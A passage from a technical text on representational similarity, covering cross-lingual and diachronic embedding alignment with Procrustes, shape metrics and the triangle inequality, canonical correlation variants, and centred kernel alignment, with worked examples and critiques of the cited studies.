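English and Italian are a convenient pair because they are related and both have plenty of text. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested less convenient pairs in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They trained 300-dimensional embeddings on each language's Wikipedia, fitted a rotation to words spelled the same in both languages, and refined it with Procrustes. The first candidate translation of an English test word was correct 82.6 per cent of the time for Spanish, 52.6 per cent for Polish, 39.2 per cent for Turkish and 28.0 per cent for Finnish.

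These scores don't establish that the geometry of meaning differs more between distant languages, because Estonian and Finnish are close relatives and that pair scored 24.4 per cent, below either language's score with English. The amount of text also differed, with about 12 million words from the Finnish Wikipedia against 363 million for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues argue that this can't be the explanation, since a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words didn't help. But they tested that corpus with a method that has to find its initial rotation without any word pairs, and that method had already failed for Finnish. More text might still have improved the rotation fitted to known pairs.

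In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020), the same three researchers, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, tested this directly. They trained embeddings for Spanish, a well-resourced language, on small samples of Wikipedia and mapped English onto them. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct translation always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With full Wikipedias, Spanish scored 0.572 and Quechua 0.066. With about 409,000 words each, Spanish scored 0.037, slightly below Quechua's 0.054. Even two English embeddings did not align perfectly when one of them came from a small corpus. Perfect alignment required about a million sentences for frequent words and five million for infrequent ones.

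Language still seems to matter somewhat. The gap between Spanish and Basque shrank from 0.291 to 0.243 when Vulić and colleagues matched the amount of text and its topics, then to 0.129 when they also reduced words to their dictionary forms. The last step narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the Spanish score, from 0.663 to 0.533, so it doesn't show that inflection makes Basque hard to align. On this evidence, a large Procrustes distance between two languages is ambiguous, because poor training can produce it as easily as a real difference in meaning. To try to prevent the mismatch, *IsoVec* (2022) adds a term to the skip-gram loss that rewards similarity to the other language's geometry.

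### Distant decades

*Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) used Procrustes to align word embeddings from successive decades, using six collections of historical text in four languages. After alignment, the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two decades measures how much its meaning has changed.

Hamilton and colleagues found that, on the largest English collection, Word2Vec got the direction right for all of the known shifts they tested, such as "gay" moving towards "lesbian" and away from "happy". This result provides little evidence about the alignment, because the test tracks the cosine between two words within each decade, which no rotation can change. The alignment matters only when comparing a word with its own earlier vector. They did this for English fiction and inspected the ten words that had moved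 furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged that seven of the Word2Vec words had really changed meaning. One of the others, "romance", reflected advertisements in the scanned books. Ten words judged by the researchers themselves are limited evidence, though this was a sensible first test.

*An Improved Historical Embedding without Alignment* (2019) points out that using one rotation for the whole vocabulary assumes that most words have kept their meanings. To see what happens otherwise, suppose input 1 in the running example moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and the other three stay where they are. The true displacements are 2.83 for input 1 and zero for the rest. Procrustes minimises the total squared error, so it rotates the whole table by about 34 degrees to reduce the error on input 1. Input 1 then appears to have moved by only 1.89, input 2 by 1.16, and the other two by 0.58 each.

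With thousands of stable words, one changed word has little effect on the rotation, but many related changes can shift it. *Fake it Till You Make it* (2021) describes the same two errors in real text, where global alignment can draw together the vectors of a word whose sense has changed and push apart those of stable words. Fitting the rotation only to words believed to be stable reduces the problem. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), which compares Sinhala texts from different centuries, uses 210 anchor words. It also reports ‖Q − I‖ as the size of the rotation. When embeddings have different random orientations, that number mostly reflects the difference in orientation and doesn't measure change in the language.

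### Offsets, scale and unequal widths

Most comparisons of neural networks centre both tables before fitting the rotation, which removes any constant offset. The distance still depends on scale, so X and 2X are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart. Fitting a scale factor a together with the rotation can correct for this. The best a for moving X onto Y is ‖XᵀY‖*/‖X‖², and the remaining squared error is ‖Y‖² − ‖XᵀY‖*²/‖X‖². This error is in the units of the target, so moving X onto Y can give a different error from moving Y onto X.

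Dividing both tables by their Frobenius norms avoids the asymmetry. The similarity is then a cosine,

cos θ = ‖XᵀY‖* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

which is 8/10 = 0.8 for X and Z. The squared distance between the normalised tables is 2 − 2 cos θ, and the angle θ can itself serve as a distance. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes θ as the angle left between two representations after removing rotations and reflections. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, include versions of all three distances below.

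| Distance | Preparation | X and Y | X and Z | X and 2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | centre | 0 | 2 | 3.16 |
| Normalised Procrustes | centre, divide by norm | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Angular (radians) | centre, divide by norm | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues use "distance" for the squared value after normalisation, which ranges from 0 to 2 and would be 0.4 for X and Z. Unrelated tables don't reach 2, because the best rotation always produces some agreement by chance.

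If two tables have different numbers of columns, padding the narrower one with columns of zeros makes their widths equal and preserves its geometry exactly. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the distance still satisfies the triangle inequality. The padding is needed only to write down a square Q. The distance can be computed without it, because the nuclear norm of XᵀY is defined for any shape and extra zeros don't change it. Reducing the wider table to its principal components can also make the widths match, but it discards anything outside those components.

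The Procrustes distance can compare representations of different widths because it depends only on the inner products within each representation, as the PIP distance does. It equals the *Bures distance*, a standard distance between positive semidefinite matrices, between the two Gram matrices. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) use this fact in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They also prove that, after suitable normalisation, the Procrustes distance constrains how much linear decoders of the two representations differ on average, although this average can hide a large difference on the task a user cares about.

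### Shape metrics and the triangle inequality

Grouping, searching or plotting thousands of networks works best when the distance between them is a *metric*. A metric is zero only for equivalent representations, is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two representations is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, build a family of such metrics from the statistics of shapes. They choose a group of orthogonal transformations, meaning a set that contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. The smallest distance between two representations over all transformations in the group is then a metric. The group of all orthogonal transformations gives the Procrustes distance, while the group of permutations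 gives a stricter comparison that matches neurons one to one.

The proof of the triangle inequality is short. For three tables K, L and M, let Q₁ be the best rotation of L onto K, and Q₂ the best rotation of M onto L. Applying Q₂ and then Q₁ to M may not give the best fit to K, but it can't beat the best, so

d(K, M) ≤ ‖K − MQ₂Q₁‖ ≤ ‖K − LQ₁‖ + ‖LQ₁ − MQ₂Q₁‖ = d(K, L) + d(L, M).

The last step holds because rotating L and MQ₂ together leaves the distance between them unchanged. A general invertible map can stretch that distance, so the argument doesn't extend to such maps. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by first whitening the tables, which equalises the spread in all directions. Rotating one whitened table onto the other then gives a metric version of CCA.

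The triangle inequality guarantees that two networks close to a third are also fairly close to each other, so a cluster built around one network can't contain members that are far apart. It also speeds up searches. If a query is at distance 1 from a reference network and a candidate is at distance 10 from it, the candidate must be at least 9 from the query, so the search can skip computing that distance.

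A measure can lose these guarantees through a change of scale that seems harmless. Suppose the angle θ is 30 degrees between representations A and B, 30 degrees between B and C, and 60 degrees between A and C. These angles satisfy the triangle inequality with equality. But 1 − cos θ is about 0.13 for each of the first two pairs and 0.5 for A and C, almost twice the sum of the other two values, so it violates the inequality. The squared Procrustes distance after normalisation equals 2(1 − cos θ), so it violates the inequality too.

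Williams and colleagues found such violations in real data. They compared how 48 mouse brain regions responded to a film and, separately, compared 2,000 image networks from a public collection. With 1 − cos θ as the measure, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions were involved in at least one violation, as were about 10 per cent of the sampled pairs of networks when compared at their first layer. Replacing the measure with θ moderately changed the hierarchical clustering of brain regions, and the two trees were about 85 per cent similar.

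They then placed each representation as a point in ordinary space, so that straight-line distances approximated the angular ones. About 20 dimensions gave good approximations. With enough dimensions, 95 per cent of distances were off by a factor of at most about 1.05 for the brain regions and 1.10 for the networks. The triangle inequality doesn't guarantee such small errors, so this is an empirical finding about these two collections. With two dimensions, as in the usual plots, the distortion was large. Standard regression methods applied to the points could predict a network's test accuracy moderately well, even from its first layer.

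For networks that process images, Williams and colleagues recommend rotating only the channels, which are the features a layer computes at each position in the image. If every feature at every position were treated as a separate column, rotations could scramble the image, and two layers with quite different spatial patterns could count as identical. This would also require far more computation.

### When a good rotation must exist

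Checking whether two representations are close to rotated copies of each other usually requires fitting the rotation. A theorem published by Maystre and colleagues in October 2025 gives a guarantee without the fit. As noted earlier, if the PIP distance is at most ε, the Procrustes distance is at most (2p)^¼ √ε. The tables must have the same inputs in the same order and the same width, after padding if necessary. They don't need to be centred or have full rank. Earlier bounds of this kind depended on the smallest singular value and became useless when it was close to zero.

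The proof replaces each table with the square root of its Gram matrix, which has the same geometry but no arbitrary orientation. An inequality from operator theory bounds the distance between the two square roots when the Gram matrices are close, which gives the √ε. The inequality uses a norm based on fourth powers of singular values, and converting to the Frobenius norm introduces the factor (2p)^¼ because the difference of the square roots has rank at most 2p.

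In the running example the PIP distance between X and Z is 8.49, so by the theorem some rotation brings them within 4.12 of each other. The best rotation brings them within 2. The bound is attained for two inputs in one dimension with X = (c, c) and Y = (c, −c), written as columns. The only rotations in one dimension are 1 and −1, and each leaves one input mismatched.

A version for averages is easier to apply. If the root-mean-square difference between the inner products is δ, the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2p) δ per vector. Rettenmeier's 300-dimensional Word2Vec runs, with vectors scaled to length 1, had typical cosine differences of about 0.015 when the document order stayed the same. For these runs, the theorem guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.82 between a word's two vectors after alignment. Runs on resampled documents had differences of about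 0.058, which lowers the guarantee to 0.29. Real alignments are usually much better than this worst case. Across 21 pairs of text embedding models, Maystre and colleagues measured distances well below their bound.

They tested the rotation in three applications:

- **Retrained recommenders.** They trained film embeddings on overlapping six-month windows of ratings and searched for similar films across versions. Without alignment the search failed, and Procrustes gave the best results of the methods they compared. For predicting a film's genre with a classifier trained on the old version, it beat an unconstrained linear map but lost to three methods that alter the training itself.
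- **Upgraded search queries.** They encoded documents with one model and queries with another. Retrieval almost completely failed before alignment. A rotation fitted to 10,000 documents made it work, and in two of three tasks a stronger query model then improved on the original system.
- **Mixed text and images.** In models that place both in one space, the two kinds of vector tend to form separate clusters. Rotating one kind onto the other and then centring gave the best search results overall, ahead of centring alone.

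In the search experiments, an unconstrained linear map often retrieved worse than the rotation, even though it must fit the sample at least as closely. Maystre and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained map distorts useful geometry in the stronger query model, while the rotation preserves it. The unconstrained map sometimes did better when the new query model was weaker than the old one.

### Inspecting the map, and its blind spots

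Procrustes returns Q itself, which shows how the two spaces correspond. Some embedding models are trained to put most of the information in their leading columns, so that users can shorten the vectors. Maystre and colleagues compared two such models and found that Q mostly matched the first 16 to 32 columns of one with the leading columns of the other. The rows of XQ − Y show which inputs fit badly, and Hamilton and colleagues used this to find words whose meanings had changed. A PIP distance can also be broken down by input, but it doesn't provide the aligned vectors.

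Large directions dominate the result. If we delete the short arm of the cross in X, we lose one of its two dimensions, but the cosine with the original is still 0.89. The normalised inner product of the Gram matrices is even higher, at 0.97. A direction with singular value s in both tables contributes s² to the nuclear norm of XᵀY but s⁴ to the inner product of the Gram matrices, so Procrustes gives small directions more weight than the PIP distance does. It still gives them much less weight than CCA, which weights all directions equally.

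The other limitation arises when two representations are not related by a rotation. A linear classifier could use X and Z equally well, yet no rotation reduces the distance between them below 2. The same remaining distance could also come from noise or from large changes in the embeddings of a few inputs. Fitting an unconstrained linear map helps distinguish these cases. If that map predicts the embeddings of held-out inputs much better than the rotation does, the representations probably differ by a stretch.

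## Image classifiers trained from different seeds: canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result when a representation is stretched as well as when it is rotated. Statisticians have used it since the 1930s to relate two sets of measurements, and Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues adapted it in *SVCCA* (2017) to compare the layers of neural networks. They measured how similar the layers were in networks trained from different seeds. The networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

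Canonical correlation treats each neuron's column of activations as a vector with n coordinates, one per input. The columns of a layer span a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of the layer's neurons on those inputs. Two layers that span the same subspace count as the same, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

### Angles between subspaces

For two centred tables X and Y, CCA works as follows:

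1. *Whiten* each table. Replace X with X̂ = X(XᵀX)^(−½), whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the columns of X. Do the same for Y.
2. Multiply the results to get X̂ᵀŶ.
3. Take the singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … of this product. These are the canonical correlations.
4. Average the correlations, or their squares, over the width of the narrower table. The score lies between 0 and 1.

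Every weighted sum of X's columns that has length 1 can be written as X̂a, where a is a unit vector, and every such sum of Y's columns can be written as Ŷb, where b is a unit vector. Step 3 gives correlations because the correlation between these sums is aᵀX̂ᵀŶb, whose maximum is the largest singular value of X̂ᵀŶ. Each later singular value is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier pairs. The canonical correlations are also the cosines of the *principal angles* between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other.

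In the running example, whitening undoes the halving and doubling that turned X into Z, so X̂ and Ẑ are the same table. Their product X̂ᵀẐ is the identity, and both correlations are 1. For the rotated copy Y, the product X̂ᵀŶ is the quarter-turn, whose singular values are also both 1. CCA therefore scores both Y and Z as identical to X, although the Procrustes distance between X and Z is 2.

The table W, with rows (2, 1), (−2, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −2), matches X less than perfectly. Its first column is the same as X's, and its second has a correlation of 0.58 with X's second. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.58, with a mean of 0.79 and a mean square of 0.67. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean square is the share of the variance in X̂ that a linear regression on the other table explains.

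### Discarding or down-weighting small directions

Whitening gives every direction the same weight, however little the layer's activity varies along it. Suppose two layers each have 200 directions, of which 50 match perfectly and 150 are faint, unrelated noise. Ignoring chance correlations, the mean canonical correlation is 50/200 = 0.25, even if the networks' classifications depend only on the 50 shared directions.

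Raghu and colleagues' solution is *singular vector CCA*, or SVCCA. It keeps only the largest principal components of each table, enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and then applies CCA to them. If the noise makes up less than 1 per cent of the variance in each layer, this removes it and the mean correlation rises to 1. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the cutoff. The formula in its appendix adds up the singular values, but variance is proportional to their squares, so it keeps more directions than a true 99 per cent rule would.

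Their example of why truncating first is necessary is less convincing. Layer A has 50 useful directions. Layer B has those 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and layer C has those 50 plus 150 other useful directions. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C. Truncating first reduces B to 50 directions and leaves C with 200, but both pairs still score 1 because the average divides by the smaller number of directions, which is 50 in both cases.

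*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that SVCCA does not ignore every invertible map, because a stretch can change which components remain after truncation. In the running example, SVCCA with a cutoff of 80 per cent keeps only the horizontal arm of X and only the vertical arm of Z. These are uncorrelated, so the score for X and Z falls from 1 to 0, while the score for X and Y stays at 1.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, weight the directions instead of discarding some. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled early remained stable, while the 100 least settled soon stopped resembling the layer at other times. Morcos and colleagues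 took the unstable directions to be noise.

Their *projection-weighted CCA* multiplies each correlation ρᵢ by a weight proportional to

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where xⱼ is column j of X and hᵢ is the i-th matched direction in X, scaled to length 1. Directions that account for more of the original activity thus count for more. For X and W the weights are ⅔ and ⅓, which gives a score of 0.86. In simulated layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs, Morcos and colleagues varied the number of shared dimensions from 20 to 199. The unweighted mean fell steeply as the share of noise grew, SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted score changed little.

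The weights come from only one of the two tables, so the score depends on which one is used. Taking them from W instead of X gives 0.80. Stretching X can also change the score. Replacing X with its stretched copy Z swaps the weights and lowers the score against W from 0.86 to 0.72. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) states that projection-weighted CCA cancels a rescaling of individual neurons. This is true when comparing a layer with its own rescaled copy, because every correlation is then 1 and so is any weighted average, but it is not true in general. Kornblith and colleagues list projection-weighted CCA as sensitive even to rotation. They also show that squaring both the correlations and the inner products in the weights turns the score into the share of X's variance that a regression on the other table explains, which is 87 per cent for X and W.

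### What the comparisons found

Raghu and colleagues took a 512-neuron layer from a CIFAR-10 network and found the directions it shared most strongly with the same layer trained from another seed. When they kept only the top 25 directions in the layer's output, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 neurons, without any retraining. They needed far more than 25 individual neurons to do as well, whether they chose the neurons at random or for their high activity. The shared directions were spread across many neurons. Keeping the 100 neurons most closely tied to the top 20 directions preserved less accuracy than keeping those directions.

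This result doesn't rely on the CCA score, because the test is how well the reduced network classifies images. It is less clear that agreement between seeds is what identifies the useful directions. A ten-class classifier may need few directions anyway, and the experiment compared the shared directions with single neurons, not with the layer's principal components. Raghu and colleagues also used CCA to compress the last five layers before the output to 35 per cent of their size with hardly any loss. For this compression, directions that correlated with the network's output scores worked better than directions shared between seeds.

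Raghu and colleagues next compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input settled first and later layers followed, except at the very top. CCA may exaggerate this pattern, because the first layers compute simple functions of the pixels and CCA treats any invertible mixture of those functions as finished. But the finding led to a practical method, Freeze Training, which can be tested without CCA. In a network with ten layers, it stops updating layer 1 after a tenth of the training time, layer 2 after two tenths, and so on. This saves computation, and in averages over ten runs it also improved accuracy on new images. Raghu and colleagues liken the improvement to the effect of early stopping, a standard way to limit overfitting, so it doesn't prove that the lower layers had finished learning.

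In two networks fully trained from different seeds, the first and last layers were similar and the middle layers less so. The low scores in the middle may be partly due to CCA itself. In a later test by Kornblith and colleagues, it rarely matched a layer to its counterpart in a network trained from another seed.

Morcos and colleagues used the projection-weighted score to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. The second group could reach near-zero training error only by memorising. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In the later layers, the generalising networks resembled one another much more than the memorising ones did. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising and a generalising one, even though they had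 learned the same wrong labels. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not distinguish the two groups.

In these experiments, Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image, which gave one column per filter. The standard network had at most 512 columns, so there were probably many more images than columns. That makes these scores more trustworthy than scores computed with a separate column for every position.

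Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter to seven times the standard. Wider networks were more similar to one another and more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy. They suggest that the distance between networks could therefore predict test accuracy without a validation set. But width could have affected both, so the correlation doesn't establish that CCA distance can identify the better of two networks of the same size. In a separate sweep of 200 networks with identical architecture, CCA distances formed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates.

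### Should a measure ignore stretching?

Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear map, while Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should be unchanged only by rotations and overall scaling. The argument for the wider invariance is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map A. A fully connected layer computes σ(XW + b), where W now stands for its weights, b for its biases and σ for a fixed nonlinear function. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged, just as skip-gram's context vectors can undo a stretch of its word vectors. X and XA therefore seem to be equally good versions of one representation.

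*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason for using CCA on the last layer. In a language model or a classifier, the log-ratio of the probabilities of labels y and y₀ is f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)), where f(x) is the embedding of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. Suppose two models always give the same probabilities, and the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for the same p labels form the columns of an invertible matrix in each model, L in the first and L′ in the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The two embeddings differ by an invertible linear map, so CCA correctly scores them as identical.

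The theorem requires more labels than embedding dimensions. Language models easily meet this condition because they have tens of thousands of tokens and about a thousand dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has ten labels, meets it only if its last hidden layer has at most nine neurons. The conclusion also fails for models that are only nearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, although no linear map relates their embeddings. They also found a similar mismatch between some CIFAR-10 networks that performed equally well.

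Kornblith and colleagues argue against the wider invariance because stretching the activations affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most, so if training stops early, or if many solutions fit the data, the result depends on the scale of each direction. By contrast, if the distribution of starting weights has no preferred direction, as with independent normal weights, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training paths.

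In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) whitened the vectors from one image encoder, rotated them onto their canonical directions with respect to a second encoder, and trained a linear classifier on the result. For the smallest encoder they kept all 192 dimensions, so the map was invertible and the classifier could express exactly the same set of predictions as before. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, still rose from 34.2 to about 44.8 per cent. On Caltech-101, a smaller collection with very uneven classes, the same kind of map lowered another encoder's accuracy from 86.3 to 55.2 per cent.

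Whitening is a more likely explanation for the ImageNet gain than knowledge from the larger partner, which Lewis and colleagues credit. Three partners of very different sizes gave almost the same accuracy, between 44.7 and 44.8 per cent, and whitening changes what a classifier learns in a fixed number of training steps. Training a classifier on whitened vectors without any partner would test this explanation.

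Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of directions carries information. When they coloured CIFAR-10 images by the two largest principal components of one network's layer, the same pattern of colours appeared in a network trained from a different seed. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these large components, and methods such as style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another, use such distances successfully. A measure that ignores all stretching gives the same score whether two networks share only their large components or only their small ones.

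The argument from the next layer is also weaker for transformers with RMSNorm. A stretch, unlike a rotation, generally changes the lengths of the rows, so the weights after the normalization can't absorb it.

Much of the disagreement is about which predictor will use the representation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) argues that similarity depends on the capacity of that predictor. Two representations can be different for a restricted predictor but equivalent for a more flexible one. A linear predictor can use X and Z equally well unless large weights are penalized, in which case the halved column of Z is harder to use than the original column in X.

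*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* makes this exact. The best least-squares prediction of a target z from X is X̂X̂ᵀz, and from Y it is ŶŶᵀz. Averaged over random uncorrelated targets with unit variance, the inner product of the two predictions is

tr(X̂X̂ᵀŶŶᵀ) = ‖X̂ᵀŶ‖² = Σ ρᵢ².

When two activation tables have the same width, dividing the sum of their squared canonical correlations by that width gives the mean squared canonical correlation. This CCA score is the average agreement between linear decoders fitted without a penalty on their weights. Penalizing the size of the weights leads to linear CKA instead.

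*Canonical ridge*, a regularised form of CCA, spans a continuum between CCA and linear CKA. It multiplies the contribution of a direction with squared singular value λ by λ/(λ + κ). At κ = 0 all directions count equally, as in CCA. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to λ and the score, suitably normalised, approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advise against canonical ridge for exploratory comparisons because the choice of κ changes what "similar" means.

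### When a layer is wider than the data

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between very wide layers. Let s be any measure with s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible matrix A. If X and Y are n by p tables of rank n, which requires p ≥ n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every table Z.

1. The n rows of X are linearly independent. If p is larger than n, add p − n further rows that span all the directions perpendicular to them. This gives a square invertible matrix X′ with X as its top n rows.
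2. Extend Y to an invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. It is a product of invertible matrices, so it is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The top n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

The proof holds regardless of what the networks learned. If the columns of two layers each span the whole space of possible outputs on n inputs, they span the same space, so CCA gives the layers a perfect score. Image classifiers can easily have enough neurons for this to happen. One of Kornblith and colleagues' networks has 96 filters in its first layer, each applied at 32 × 32 positions, which makes 98,304 neurons, while CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images.

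Centring lowers the threshold slightly, because centred columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Even well below the threshold, some correlations can be forced to equal 1, because two p-dimensional subspaces of this space must share at least 2p − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a correlation of exactly 1. In the running example, this bound is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, so the first correlation between X and W had to be perfect. Two layers with 512 neurons each, compared on 1,000 inputs, must have at least 25 perfect correlations, and chance raises the others too.

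To compare the same convolutional layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each position in each image as a separate input, with its own row, and each filter as a column. This gives more rows and fewer columns, but it works only if the positions in the two layers correspond. For layers of different kinds, they flatten all positions into columns, which again gives too many columns for the number of rows.

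### Where CCA is still the right choice

CCA suits studies of what a linear readout could recover, provided there are many more inputs than columns, because too few inputs inflate the similarity it reports. On 75,804 tokens of text, for example, it matched the layers of translation networks about as well as the alternatives did. In neuroscience, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that when researchers record only a small sample of neurons, both CCA and CKA underestimate the similarity of the full populations.

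*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) fits these conditions. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are speech models that learn by predicting labels for hidden stretches of audio. Earlier work had found that the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 carry less information about words and phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The cause could have been wav2vec 2.0's training objective, or that HuBERT trains in rounds, with each new model learning from labels derived from the previous one.

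Huo and Dunbar used projection-weighted CCA to compare each layer with a table marking which phoneme, word or speaker each input contained. They used up to 7,800 phoneme samples and 7,500 word samples, about ten times the 768 columns in a layer. They regularised the fit and used separate data for fitting, tuning and testing, which guards against correlations that exist only in the fitted sample. Their question was also linear, since they asked whether weighted sums of neurons could identify the word or phoneme. A high score doesn't show that the model uses that information.

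The difference came from the number of training rounds. After one round, the word score peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. After two rounds, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Training HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's objective had no comparable effect. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds combined still resembled the first-round models, so extra training time alone doesn't explain the change.

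## Matching the layers of ten networks: centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test of similarity measures, using two networks of the same design trained from different seeds. For any layer in one network, the most similar layer in the other should be the one at the same depth. They trained ten such networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and counted how often each measure picked the right layer. They left out the last of each network's ten layers, which produces the class scores, so a random guess would be right one time in nine.

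Their own candidate was centred kernel alignment (CKA), the normalised inner product of two centred Gram matrices. They also ran the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, comparing activations at four positions within each of an encoder's twelve sublayers. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the encoders, it gives the lowest and highest percentages across the four positions.

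| Measure | Image classifiers | Translation encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 to 95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 to 89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 to 90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear CKA without normalisation | 22.2 | not tested |
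| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5 to 76.5 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1 to 98.1 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 to 95.8 |

On the image classifiers, linear CKA matched almost every layer correctly, while most versions of CCA did about as well as guessing. The mean canonical correlation did far worse than guessing, so it must have favoured particular wrong layers. The differing widths of the layers probably explain this. For two unrelated layers, the mean squared correlation is roughly the width of the wider layer divided by the number of inputs. The first layer of these networks has 16 filters at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 neurons, and there were 50,000 training images, so comparing a narrower layer with it gives about 0.33 by chance. The seventh layer has only 2,304 neurons, so comparing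 it with its counterpart in another network gives about 0.05 by chance. A late layer can therefore look more like the other network's first layer than like its own counterpart.

The translation encoders don't have this problem, because all their sublayers have the same width and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. Every measure did much better than the one-in-twelve accuracy of guessing, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four positions. The result for image classifiers is therefore good evidence against using CCA on very wide layers of unequal size, but not evidence that CKA is the better measure everywhere. Kornblith and colleagues left orthogonal Procrustes out of the test, although it can handle wide layers too.

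The test assumes that layers at the same depth correspond. This is plausible for the image classifiers but less clear for Transformers, where each sublayer adds its output to a running total. The totals before and after a sublayer can be nearly the same, so confusing them is a small mistake. Linear CKA's lowest score, 73.6 per cent, came from the position just after a sublayer's output is added.

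### From inner products to a score

CKA uses the same Gram matrices as the PIP distance but takes their inner product instead of their difference. This inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, can also be written in terms of neurons:

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖².

The left-hand side multiplies the inner product of two inputs in one network by their inner product in the other, and sums this over all pairs of inputs. The right-hand side sums the squared inner products over all pairs of neurons, one from each network. The two sums are always equal, so one can use whichever matrices are smaller.

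Dividing by the norms of the two Gram matrices gives linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where both tables are centred. This is the cosine of the angle between the Gram matrices. It lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling either table doesn't change it.

In the running example, CKA is 68/68 = 1 for X and its rotated copy Y, and 32/68 ≈ 0.47 for X and the distorted table Z. The second value is the same as the uncentred alignment found earlier because the columns already have mean zero.

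Dividing by the norms of the Gram matrices removes the effect of overall scale, as it does in RPD, the normalised version of the PIP distance. Without this normalisation, the score grows with the size of the activations, so a layer with large activations can look similar to everything. In the test on image classifiers, leaving it out lowered the accuracy of layer matching from 99.3 to 22.2 per cent.

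Centring matters for the same reason as with the PIP distance. Without it, X scores only 0.68 against a copy of itself shifted one unit to the right. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every row in both X and Z raises their uncentred score from 0.47 to 0.995. With centring, the scores are 1 and 0.47.

### Dependence and nonlinear kernels

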